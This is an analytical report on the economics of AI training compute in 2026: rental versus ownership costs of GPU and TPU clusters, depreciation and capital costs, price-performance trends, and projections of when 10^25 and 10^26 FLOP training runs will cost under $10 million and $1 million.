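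A new US Commerce Department rule added more supply by stopping Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), the rule made about 300 megawatts of computing capacity available to new customers. That would be enough power for around 144,000 GB300 chips.

SemiAnalysis attributed the lower rents to this supply, not to weaker demand. It found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. For much of 2026, five-year contracts had absorbed almost all new chips, so rentals of less than three years were scarce and the small number of deals distorted prices. 华尔街见闻 reported that in early December a customer could again negotiate for 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in about two months. NVIDIA was working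 with several cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts and planned to rent out capacity for short terms.

This explanation fits the timing, since the new supply was known and large. But weaker demand could also have lowered rents, and there was some evidence of it. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that the price of AI output had plunged during the year, as OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other and cheap open models improved. Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that the slowdown was greatest among the heaviest users. Cloud companies ultimately depend on that spending to pay their costs, so high rents would be hard to sustain if it stopped growing.

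Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, objected that SemiAnalysis was averaging two separate markets. He said rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without demanding network requirements, while large, well-connected clusters were still getting much more expensive. Musk has an interest in high rents because SpaceX rents out GPUs, although it was also looking for chips to rent at the time. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 1,300 B200s, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs about 13,000. If Musk is right, the smaller run might benefit from the new supply, provided the cluster's network were fast enough, and the larger run could cost more than ten times as much as the smaller one.

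## What the runs cost those who own their chips, 2020 to 2026

At early December 2026 rents, a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $22 million on H100s or B200s. A company that owned GB200s could complete the same run for about $5 million, including the run's share of the chips' purchase price, the building, the electricity and the cost of capital. The gap between renting and owning had never been this wide. In October 2025, renting an H100 cost only 20% more than owning one.

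### From purchase price to hourly cost

An owner pays most of the cost before the chips do any work. To compare it with a rent, one has to spread the purchase over the hours in which the chips are in use:

ownership cost per GPU-hour = (purchase price × capital recovery factor + yearly running costs) ÷ hours in use per year

The capital recovery factor is the share of the purchase price that the owner must earn back each year to recover the whole sum, with interest, by the end of the equipment's life. It works like the payment on a mortgage:

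capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders expect) and n is the life in years. At 9% over five years, the factor is 0.257. Patel and Nishball gave a 2025 price of $250,000 for an H100 server with its share of networking and storage. At that price, the owner has to earn back about $64,000 a year, which is $0.92 per GPU-hour when divided among eight chips and 8,760 hours. Without the cost of capital, it would be $0.71.

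Buildings last longer than servers, so their factor is lower. Epoch AI's 2026 model of a data centre uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building. At a 9% cost of capital, these factors correspond to lives of about five and a half years and 14 years.

Running costs consist of electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The electricity bill includes cooling and distribution losses, which in Epoch AI's model add 14% to the power used by the computing equipment. The owner pays for the chips and the building even when the chips are idle, so idle time raises the cost of each useful hour. If the chips are in use 80% of the time, each useful hour costs up to 25% more than if they were always in use.

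### Owners of V100s, A100s and H100s

Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, calculated that a cloud company with an ordinary data centre and expensive debt paid $7,025 a month in capital costs and $1,871 in hosting for an eight-H100 server, or $1.525 per GPU-hour. At the article's interest rate of 13%, the capital payments would repay about $309,000 over five years, which fits the server prices Pascal reported that summer. A 10^25 FLOP run cost such a company $10.7 million. Using Epoch AI's capital recovery factor of 0.24, which suits a company that can borrow more cheaply, lowers the hourly cost to $1.38 and the cost of the run to $9.7 million.

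For the older A100, Cottier and colleagues list a 2020 price of $15,000. They multiply it by 1.66 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network between servers, which gives $30,600 per chip. Including the server and network raises the 2018 price of a V100 from $11,458 to $23,800.

Hosting costs depend mainly on power. An eight-H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, compared with about 6.5 for eight A100s and 3.5 for eight V100s. The table scales the 2023 hosting cost in proportion to power and uses a factor of 0.24 throughout.

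| Chip and year | Hardware cost per chip | Ownership cost per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2020 | $23,800 | $0.76 | $42 million | $424 million |
| A100, 2021 | $30,600 | $1.04 | $23 million | $232 million |
| H100, 2023 | $38,600 | $1.38 | $9.7 million | $97 million |

The V100 row is the least certain because the chip had become cheaper by 2020, but few developers could reach 40% utilisation on it. At GPT-3's 21% utilisation, the 10^25 FLOP run would have cost $81 million.

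Two other estimates support the H100 row. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's model, a data centre of NVIDIA's own H100 servers cost a total of $10.8 million per megawatt a year. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, that is $1.57 per GPU-hour, or $11.0 million for 10^25 FLOP. In their 2025 benchmarks, Patel and Nishball priced pre-training Llama 3 405B at $29.1 million with no rental margin, which scales to $8.0 million for 10^25 FLOP. This figure is lower mainly because the benchmark reached 54% utilisation.

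### What GPT-4 cost by two methods

Cottier and colleagues calculated the cost of owning hardware in a different way. They asked how much value the chips lost while the model was training:

cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32 + electricity

They assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. The value falls fastest at first, at a rate of 32% a year, and most runs are short enough that this initial rate is a good approximation. If the developer had already owned the chips for a while, the calculation starts from their reduced value.

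GPT-4 cost $40 million by this method, while buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. Training reportedly took 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $19 million at the same rate. The run reportedly used 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which works out to about $0.70 per GPU-hour, a third less than the A100 figure in the table. The chips were no longer new when the run began, and the method leaves out the cost of the building, maintenance and interest.

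The other method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud rental price, normally the price with a three-year commitment. Its estimates were about twice as high on average. If that ratio holds for GPT-4, renting the chips would have cost roughly $80 million, or $37 million per 10^25 FLOP.

Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two models with known costs. For the final run of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model, they inferred a true cost of about $1.2 million from the project's grant and its energy use. The ownership method gave $0.8–0.9 million and the cloud method $2 million. For OPT-175B, the cost inferred from Meta's training log was $1.98 million, while the ownership method gave $0.7 million and the cloud method $1.5 million. The ownership estimates were too low in both cases, as expected given the costs they omit. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% range for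 any single estimate runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure.

### Why the largest runs grew more expensive

The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues estimated this from 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. If the trend continues, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

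A run of fixed size became cheaper over the same years, so compute grew faster than spending. If each year the price of an operation fell by 28% and spending rose 2.4-fold, compute grew 3.3-fold a year.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of developing a model, including experiments, rose about 22-fold, from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. Training compute rose about 70-fold, so the cost per operation fell by roughly two-thirds.

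Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends the ownership cost of a 10^26 FLOP run on GB200s in about half a day.

### A gigawatt of GB200s in 2026

Epoch AI's current data-centre model, published in May 2026, describes a typical site owned by a large American cloud company, with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all GB200 racks. The site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the building costs spread over the equipment's life, the total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt.

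Electricity costs about $590 million a year, 7% of the total, or around 12 cents per GPU-hour. This includes the 14% for cooling and distribution and uses Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average draw of 71% of the equipment's capacity.

To convert the yearly total into an hourly cost per chip, one needs to know how many chips a megawatt supports. A GB200 rack draws about 132 kilowatts, which allows 7.6 racks or 545 chips per megawatt:

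$8.5 million ÷ (545 × 8,760 hours) = $1.78 per GPU-hour

At the standard assumption of 40% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP run takes 2.8 million GPU-hours on GB200s and costs $4.9 million. A 10^26 FLOP run costs $49 million.

Hardware prices provide a check on the number of chips per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the hardware for a gigawatt of servers at $30 billion, which buys about 550 chips per megawatt at Patel and Nishball's price of $3.9 million per rack, including networking and storage. In the 2026 model, however, servers account for 60% of the yearly cost. At a factor of 0.24 and $3.1 million for a rack without networking, that share buys only about 490 chips per megawatt. With that many chips, the hourly cost would be nearly $2.00 and the smaller run would cost $5.5 million.

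SemiAnalysis' own estimate falls between these two. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, put the cost of owning GB200s in July at $1.84 per GPU-hour, or $5.1 million for 10^25 FLOP.

The lifetime of the equipment makes a larger difference. Epoch AI calculates that the site would cost $13 billion a year if servers and networking lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

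| Lifetime of servers and networking | Ownership cost per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP if chips are in use 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.72 | $7.6 million | $76 million | $9.5 million |
| About 5.5 years | $1.78 | $4.9 million | $49 million | $6.2 million |
| 7 years | $1.47 | $4.1 million | $41 million | $5.1 million |

Even in the table's worst case, with a three-year chip life and a fifth of the hours idle, owning costs less than half as much as renting in December 2026. Training in 8 bits would reduce the central figure from $4.9 million to between $3.1 million and $3.8 million if it ran 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, as it did in H100 benchmarks.

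### Dearer memory and servers

There is little sign that owners' costs for the GB200 rose sharply with the price of memory. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips. But Patel and Nishball's figures for August 2025 implied a cost of about $2.27 per GPU-hour, more than the $1.84 of July 2026. The two estimates may describe different kinds of buyer, so the cost did not necessarily fall.

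NVIDIA has absorbed much of the increase so far. It sells its systems for about four times what they cost to make, so it can pay more for components without raising its prices in proportion. It also appears to have secured much of its memory under long-term agreements. Servers make up 60% of the hourly cost in Epoch AI's model, so a 20% rise in server prices would raise that cost by about 12%, to $2.00.

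However, a company buying in late 2026 might have to choose a newer, more expensive chip. Ibarra and colleagues put the GB300 at $2.36 per GPU-hour. It is only about as fast as the GB200 in 16 bits, so 10^25 FLOP would cost $6.6 million. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, costs $3.57 per GPU-hour but is twice as fast as Blackwell in 8 bits, so 8-bit training would cost about as much per operation as on the GB200.

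### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google avoids NVIDIA's margin by designing its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), though it pays a much smaller margin to Broadcom, which helps design them. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, costs Google about 44% less per hour than a GB200 would and has a peak speed only about 10% lower.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Google's cost at $1.03 per chip-hour. At 40% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP run takes about 3.1 million chip-hours on Ironwood and costs Google $3.2 million. A 10^26 FLOP run costs $32 million.

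The advantage of Google's chips could be larger in practice. Patel, Xie and Nishball suggest 30% as a rule of thumb for training utilisation on NVIDIA chips. Inefficient software causes much of the loss, along with traffic between chips, waiting for memory and power limits. They think Google and Anthropic could reach 40% on TPUs, because both have strong engineering teams and Google's advertised speeds are more realistic than NVIDIA's. At 30%, the run on GB200s would cost $6.6 million, about twice as much as on Google's chips.

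Google's customers get part of the saving. By the same estimate, Anthropic rents Ironwood chips for about $1.60 an hour, so a 10^25 FLOP run costs it $4.9 million, the same as it costs an owner of GB200s. Anthropic also agreed to buy 400,000 of the chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, compared with $43,000 per chip for a GB200 rack.

Google probably had a similar advantage in 2021. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost Google about $5,200, compared with $15,000 for an A100 that was only 13% faster. The TPU figure is rough because it is the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and a price of $12,100 for a comparable GPU.

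Amazon avoids NVIDIA's margin in the same way with its Trainium chips, which Anthropic also uses. Amazon's cost per chip-hour is less well known than Google's, so its savings on a threshold run are hard to estimate.

### How long does an AI chip last?

Cloud companies and their critics disagree about what chip lifetime to use in these calculations. A shorter life means higher yearly costs and lower profits for companies that own many chips. The investor Michael Burry has argued for three years or less. Patel, Xie and Nishball give four to five years for a GPU cluster, and CoreWeave assumes six in its accounts. It had earlier pitched eight years to investors, a figure Patel and Nishball dismissed in 2023.

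Owners rarely have to replace broken chips within three years. The cluster of 384 A100s that trained BLOOM had one or two failures a week. Cottier and colleagues calculate that even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years. NVIDIA also repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty.

The stronger argument for a short chip life is that newer chips make old ones uncompetitive. In *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Patel said that if companies could buy as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth $1 an hour in 2026, when Blackwell chips were common, and $0.70 in 2027, after Rubin's release.

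The ownership figures support the lower end of that range. A GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, so if customers could freely rent GB200s at their ownership cost of $1.78 an hour, nobody would pay much more than $0.70 an hour for an H100. The owner would still keep the H100 running, because hosting it costs only about $0.32 an hour, but the remaining $0.38 would cover only about a third of the capital cost of an H100 bought in 2023. A chip can therefore lose its owner money even if it stays in use for five or six years.

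Nothing like this had happened by December 2026, when an H100 rented for $3.08 an hour, slightly more than in early 2023. A three-year life was clearly too pessimistic for chips bought in 2023, though mainly because new chips were scarce. It could still prove right for chips bought in 2026 if supply catches up with demand.

Cottier and colleagues' assumption that hardware loses 28% of its value a year is a reasonable middle estimate. It leaves 38% of the value after three years, almost the same as the 40% left under equal yearly write-offs over five years. Even the choice between writing hardware off over three years and over seven changes the cost of a threshold run by a factor of less than two.

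### Why renting costs several times as much as owning

The next table compares the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run on owned chips with the cost of renting chips at the time. The rental figures for 2021, 2023 and 2025 are based on prices for contracts or large clusters. The December 2026 figures are based on the four B200 indexes because comparable contract prices are not available.

| Date | Owned chips | Cost to an owner | Cost to a renter | Ratio |
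|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A100 | $23 million | $30–55 million | 1.3–2.4 |
| Second half of 2023 | H100 | $9.7 million | $19–23 million | 1.9–2.4 |
| October 2025 | H100 | $10.0 million | $11.9 million | 1.2 |
| December 2026 | GB200 | $4.9 million | $20–28 million | 4.2–5.6 |

When chips are plentiful, cloud companies compete until the rent is close to their costs, as in 2025. In a shortage, the rent depends on what customers can earn with a chip. Patel's example is that an H100 can generate more text with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, and the text is worth more. So customers will pay more for the same chip, even though its owner's costs have not changed. In March 2026 some developers paid as much as $2.40 an hour per H100, on contracts of two to three years, when owning one cost about $1.40 an hour.

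Factories could not make enough chips and memory to add the supply that high rents would normally attract. Nishball and colleagues found that NVIDIA had not raised its prices enough to make owning as expensive as renting. They also found that hardware cost per watt would rise only from $37.4 for the GB300 to $38.1 for Rubin, although Rubin does more than twice as much work per watt. Whoever could buy chips at these prices therefore kept most of the difference between cost and rent.

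Few companies can buy on these terms. To finish 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 1,160 GB200s, which cost about $63 million at $3.9 million per rack, excluding the building. The run itself accounts for only $4.9 million. The hardware for 10^26 FLOP costs about $630 million. The buyer must also find a site with enough power, wait for delivery and have work for the chips after the run.

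NVIDIA charges large and small customers similar prices for its GPUs, according to Nishball and colleagues. But smaller cloud companies pay almost twice as much for networking, which adds about 10% to the cost of a cluster. Interest also adds to the cost. At 13% over five years, the share of the hardware's price charged each year (the capital recovery factor) is 0.284, which is 18% higher than Epoch AI's 0.24.

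Prices under long contracts fall between the two. According to Patel's interview, renting a gigawatt of capacity cost OpenAI or Anthropic $10–13 billion a year. At 545 chips per megawatt, this is $2.09 to $2.72 per GPU-hour, or $5.8 million to $7.6 million for 10^25 FLOP. Customers who signed such contracts before rents rose kept the old price.

For an owner, though, a run in December 2026 cost more than the accounts show, because the owner could have rented out the chips instead. At Silicon Data's B200 price of $7.21 per GPU-hour, the 2.8 million GPU-hours of a 10^25 FLOP run on GB200s would have brought in about $20 million, and this lost income is the run's opportunity cost.

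The $20 million is an upper estimate for many owners. An owner who offered thousands of chips at once might have to accept a lower rent, and a developer that holds its chips under a long contract may not be allowed to sublet them. AI developers can usually use their chips to run finished models for paying customers instead, so the opportunity cost of a training run is the profit they could have made on those sales in the same hours.

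## When hardware trends bring the runs below ten million and one million dollars

In December 2026, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $22 million for a renter and about $5 million for an owner of GB200s. A 10^26 FLOP run costs ten times as much. If AI chips keep improving as fast as they did from 2023 to 2025, a rented 10^25 FLOP run will cost less than $10 million around the end of 2028 and less than $1 million in 2034. The same run already costs an owner less than $10 million, and that cost would fall to $1 million around the end of 2030.

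These dates depend mostly on the doubling time of price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Each doubling halves the cost of a run of a given size. Epoch AI has measured the doubling time twice, using different data, and got rather different results.

### Price-performance from 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each GPU's peak 32-bit speed by its price, then fitted exponential trends to the full list and to smaller groups within it.

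| GPUs | Number | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 |
| Common in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 |
| With a known 16-bit speed | 91 | 2.3 years | 1.69–3.62 |

The 2.07-year figure looks the most relevant to AI training, but it comes from only 26 chips and does not differ significantly from the figure for all GPUs. Epoch AI also suspected that research groups had started to buy better GPUs, which would make progress look faster than it was. It settled on about two and a half years and called anything below two or above three implausible.

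The study ended before the H100 and the 2023 shortage. It also weighted every GPU model equally, whether AI developers bought many or none, and used 32-bit speeds although developers were already training in 16 bits.

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 study avoids the weighting problem by starting from sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many of 24 kinds of AI chip the manufacturers sold and at what price, and calculated

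price-performance = total speed of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them

Price-performance rose by 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3). Chips that sold well count for more in this estimate.

To compare chips that work in different number formats, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations a second. Doubling the speed by halving the number of bits therefore doesn't count as an improvement, so the 49% excludes what a developer saves on a threshold run by switching to 8 bits.

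The measure does favour one important chip, the GB300, whose 4-bit speed is six times its 16-bit speed, where a factor of four would be neutral. In Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 has about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. It is no faster in 16 bits and costs more, so the advantage must come from 4-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025 the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the data. Cutting its score by a third to remove this advantage and refitting the trend lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year and raises the doubling time to two years.

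Growth was also very uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, when nearly everyone was buying H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The study therefore covers only one change of NVIDIA chip generation. The 90% interval reflects how far the quarterly values scatter around the fitted line, and does not account for the possibility that later generations will be worse value than Blackwell.

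Epoch AI counted the price of the chip alone, without the server, the network or the building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found slower progress for whole systems. It analysed 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they started up between 2019 and 2025. Their speed grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost, including switches and ordinary processors, grew 1.9-fold. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years, the same as in Epoch AI's first study. The costs are mostly estimates, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues expect 90% of them to be right within a factor of three.

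### Why chip prices are not rents

Both of Epoch AI's studies used purchase prices. Rents follow those prices only if cloud companies' margins stay the same, and in 2026 margins grew sharply. According to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a cloud company could recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months at early December rents.

How much of this margin a customer pays depends on the length of the contract. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what cloud companies earn per megawatt of computing on different terms. The last two columns of the table convert those revenues using the figure of 545 GB200s per megawatt. The conversion is approximate because some of the contracts are for other chips.

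| Terms | Revenue per megawatt a year | Per GPU-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $8.40 | $23 million |
| 90 days' notice (SpaceX, estimate by HSBC) | $22–50 million | $4.60–10.50 | $13–29 million |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.20 | over $12 million |
| 5 years (NVIDIA with IREN) | $18.2–18.7 million | $3.80–3.90 | $11 million |
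| 5 years or more (Nscale, average) | $13.5 million | $2.80 | $7.8 million |
| 5 years (IREN to Microsoft) | $9.7 million | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| For comparison: building cost spread over 5 years | $8.6–11.4 million | $1.80–2.40 | $5.0–6.6 million |

The top row is close to the $22 million that the rental indexes imply, and the bottom row is close to the $5 million ownership cost. The two starting points used below are therefore the ends of a range, and a developer with a long contract pays something in between.

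Over longer periods, rents and hardware costs have moved together. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2016 based on cloud prices, and 2.4-fold based on the cost of owning the hardware. Applying a hardware trend to rents is therefore reasonable over a decade, but much less so over a year or two.

### The projection

The number of years until a run reaches a target cost is

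years = doubling time × log2(cost now ÷ target)

The cost has to halve 1.14 times (log₂ 2.2) to fall from $22 million to $10 million, a factor of 2.2. At 1.7 years per halving, that would take 1.9 years, from December 2026 to late 2028.

The next table uses three doubling times. The central one, 1.7 years, is Epoch AI's estimate. The fast one, 1.4 years, is the lower end of Epoch AI's range. The slow one, 2.5 years, comes from the 2022 study and the supercomputer data. The cost targets are in 2026 dollars.

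| Run and cost now | Target | Fast (1.4 years) | Central (1.7 years) | Slow (2.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, rented, $22 million | $10 million | mid-2028 | late 2028 | late 2029 |
| 10^25, rented, $22 million | $1 million | early 2033 | mid-2034 | early 2038 |
| 10^26, rented, $220 million | $10 million | early 2033 | mid-2034 | early 2038 |
| 10^26, rented, $220 million | $1 million | late 2037 | early 2040 | mid-2046 |
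| 10^25, owned, $5 million | $10 million | already reached | already reached | already reached |
| 10^25, owned, $5 million | $1 million | early 2030 | late 2030 | late 2032 |
| 10^26, owned, $50 million | $10 million | early 2030 | late 2030 | late 2032 |
| 10^26, owned, $50 million | $1 million | late 2034 | mid-2036 | early 2041 |

If today's cost is twice the estimate, every date moves only one doubling time later. A company that has to buy GB300s, on which the smaller run costs $6.6 million, reaches each target about eight months later than the table shows. A customer on a three-year contract at $12 million would get below $10 million by spring 2027.

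The doubling time matters more, especially for distant targets. Discounting the GB300's 4-bit speed makes it two years, so a rented run of 10^25 FLOP reaches $1 million in early 2036 instead of mid-2034. Inflation has a smaller effect. Without adjusting for it, Epoch AI found growth of 45% a year, which puts the same target nine months later in nominal dollars.

All the dates in the table are based on 16-bit training. Switching to 8-bit training, which is 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, brings every central date forward by a one-time gain of 8 to 14 months, and reliable 4-bit training might add another one-time gain of a few months.

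By the time the 10^25 FLOP run costs a renter $1 million, it will also need far fewer chips. Completing it in 100 days now takes about 1,160 GB200s. According to Pilz and colleagues, 16-bit speed grows 1.38-fold a year for a typical new AI chip and 1.6-fold a year for the chips in leading systems. If either rate continues until mid-2034, between 30 and 100 chips would be enough to finish the run in the same time. A few racks might then be enough for a run that today needs a specialised data centre.

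### How the method would have done so far

Over the past year and a half, this method would have forecast costs that were far too low. In June 2025 an H100 cost $2.36 an hour on Silicon Data's index, and a run of 10^25 FLOP cost $16.6 million. The central trend would have put the run at $9.0 million in December 2026, and the slow trend at $11 million. On the same index it cost $21.6 million, 2.4 times the central forecast. Based on one-year contracts, the run cost $11.9 million in October 2025 and should have fallen below $10 million by March 2026, but contract rents reached $2.35 an hour that month.

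Starting the projection earlier does not help much. In late 2022, a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $33 million on a typical cluster of A100s. Four years later it cost a renter a third less, when even the slow trend would have cut the price by two thirds. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because rental prices were low in late 2022 and high in December 2026. A projection that starts in December 2026 begins from that high price, so the table's dates for renters will prove too late if margins return to normal.

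Owners' costs followed the trend more closely, though they also fell more slowly than the central figure suggests.

| Starting point | Cost of 10^25 FLOP then | Cost on GB200s in 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2020 | $42 million | $4.9 million | 1.9 years |
| A100, 2021 | $23 million | $4.9 million | 2.2 years |
| H100, 2023 | $9.7 million | $4.9 million | 3.0 years |

These costs include the server, network, building and power, and assume 16-bit training, so they reflect the cost of a threshold run more directly than chip prices do. For an owner of NVIDIA chips, a date between the central and slow columns is more likely than one in the fast column.

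### What the rental market expects

Long-term contracts give some indication of future GPU rents, and Silicon Data has used them to produce a kind of forecast called the GPU Forward Curve. It covers the A100, H100 and B200 and launched on 8 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026). SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve* reported that Silicon Data builds the curve from actual rental prices and that it extends up to 36 months ahead.

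The curve has two parts. A term rate is the hourly price a customer pays today to reserve a GPU for a fixed period. A forward rate is the price for a later period that the term rates imply. If a 12-month contract costs R12 an hour and a 24-month contract R24, then, ignoring interest,

implied rate for the second year = 2 × R24 − R12

because the two-year price has to be the average of the two years. Salas, in *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, stresses that such a rate is a calculation from current prices and nobody's forecast. When it lies below the current price, traders presumably expect more supply or weaker demand.

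The curve's record so far is poor. By a second-hand account, it implied a B200 rent of $3.91 for November 2026, but the actual price was about $7.21. A 10^25 FLOP run therefore cost $22 million instead of $12 million. Silicon Data's B200 spot price rose 28% between May and November, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which puts the May price at about $5.60, already far above $3.91. Either the curve dated from before the spring increase, or it implied a steep fall that didn't happen.

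More recent term rates imply that rents will fall, but slowly. TMTPost reports that the price of 12-month contracts rose 22% over the same six months and the price of 24-month contracts rose 14%, both smaller increases than in the spot price. Silicon Data said at the launch in April that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rental. If all three prices were $5.63 in May, then by November the 12-month rate would be $6.87 and the 24-month rate $6.42, and the implied rate for the second year would be 2 × $6.42 − $6.87 = $5.97.

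At $5.97 an hour, 10^25 FLOP would cost $18 million on B200s in the year to November 2028. That is 17% less than now, while the central hardware trend gives a fall of about 46% by the middle of that year. Part of the difference may be a premium for certainty, since Silicon Data found that some customers pay more than the current rate to be sure of having chips later, which pushes the implied rate above what anyone expects. Even so, these rates give little reason to think that a renter will pay less than $10 million by the end of 2028.

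Kalshi, the prediction market, now publishes a rival curve for the B200, H200 and A100, based on its customers' trades on weekly and monthly rents, according to Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026). Its advantage over a curve calculated from contract prices is that traders lose money when they are wrong, but if trading is light, it could still be a poor guide to rents two years away.

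The supply of chips and data centres will largely decide which forecast is closer. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027, and thought the shortage could shift from buildings to chips. CFi.CN reports a concern that manufacturers will instead deliver more chips than data centres can install. Either shortage would keep rents above owners' costs. If both disappeared and rents fell to the cost of ownership, renters would immediately save as much as the central trend would save them in three and a half years.

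### Rubin costs nearly twice as much

NVIDIA's next hardware generation, Rubin, may hardly lower the cost of a run at first. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a guide published by the cloud marketplace Akash, gives a May 2026 breakdown by Morgan Stanley that compares the VR200, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, with a GB300 rack of the same size. The rows for GPUs are calculated from the shares in the breakdown.

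| | GB300 rack | VR200 rack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rack | $3.99 million | $7.8 million | +96% |
| Memory | $0.37 million | $2.0 million | +435% |
| GPUs | $2.5 million | $4.0 million | +58% |
| Whole rack, per GPU | $55,000 | $108,000 | +96% |
| GPUs alone, each | $35,000 | $55,000 | +58% |

Rubin is about twice as fast as Blackwell at 8-bit arithmetic, but it also costs more. Speed per dollar rises by 27% when only the price of the GPUs is counted, as Epoch AI does, and by 2% when the price of the whole rack is counted. Most of the difference comes from memory, because each rack holds much more of it and memory has become more expensive per unit. A trend in chip prices alone would leave this out, since the extra cost is increasingly in the parts around the chip.

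Rubin compares somewhat better on estimates of full ownership cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an 8-bit operation costs 24% less on Rubin than on the GB300, but only 3% less than on the older GB200. Under the central trend, costs should fall by a third every year. Unless software makes Rubin much faster in practice than these figures assume, owners' costs will probably stay flat for about a year, which would make every ownership date in the table a year later.

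Prices may also rise further before Rubin arrives in volume. Bloomberg reported on 22 August 2026 that NVIDIA had told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% on Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin servers shipping in early 2027, and The Information put the figure at about 17%. A 17% increase would add about 10% to an owner's cost of a run and delay each target by only three months.

The memory shortage could last longer. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary server memory would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and continue rising, more slowly, through the second half of 2027. It also expected much higher prices in 2027 for high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits next to the processor. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly four times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it reduces the supply of ordinary memory. The rise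 in memory prices is slowing the trend, but prices have usually fallen after such peaks, when new factories opened, and a fall would speed the trend up for a while.

### Power and buildings

The cost of electricity and buildings per operation falls only because newer chips do more work per watt, not because chips get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, the energy needed for a fixed amount of computing falls about 25% a year and halves every 2.4 years.

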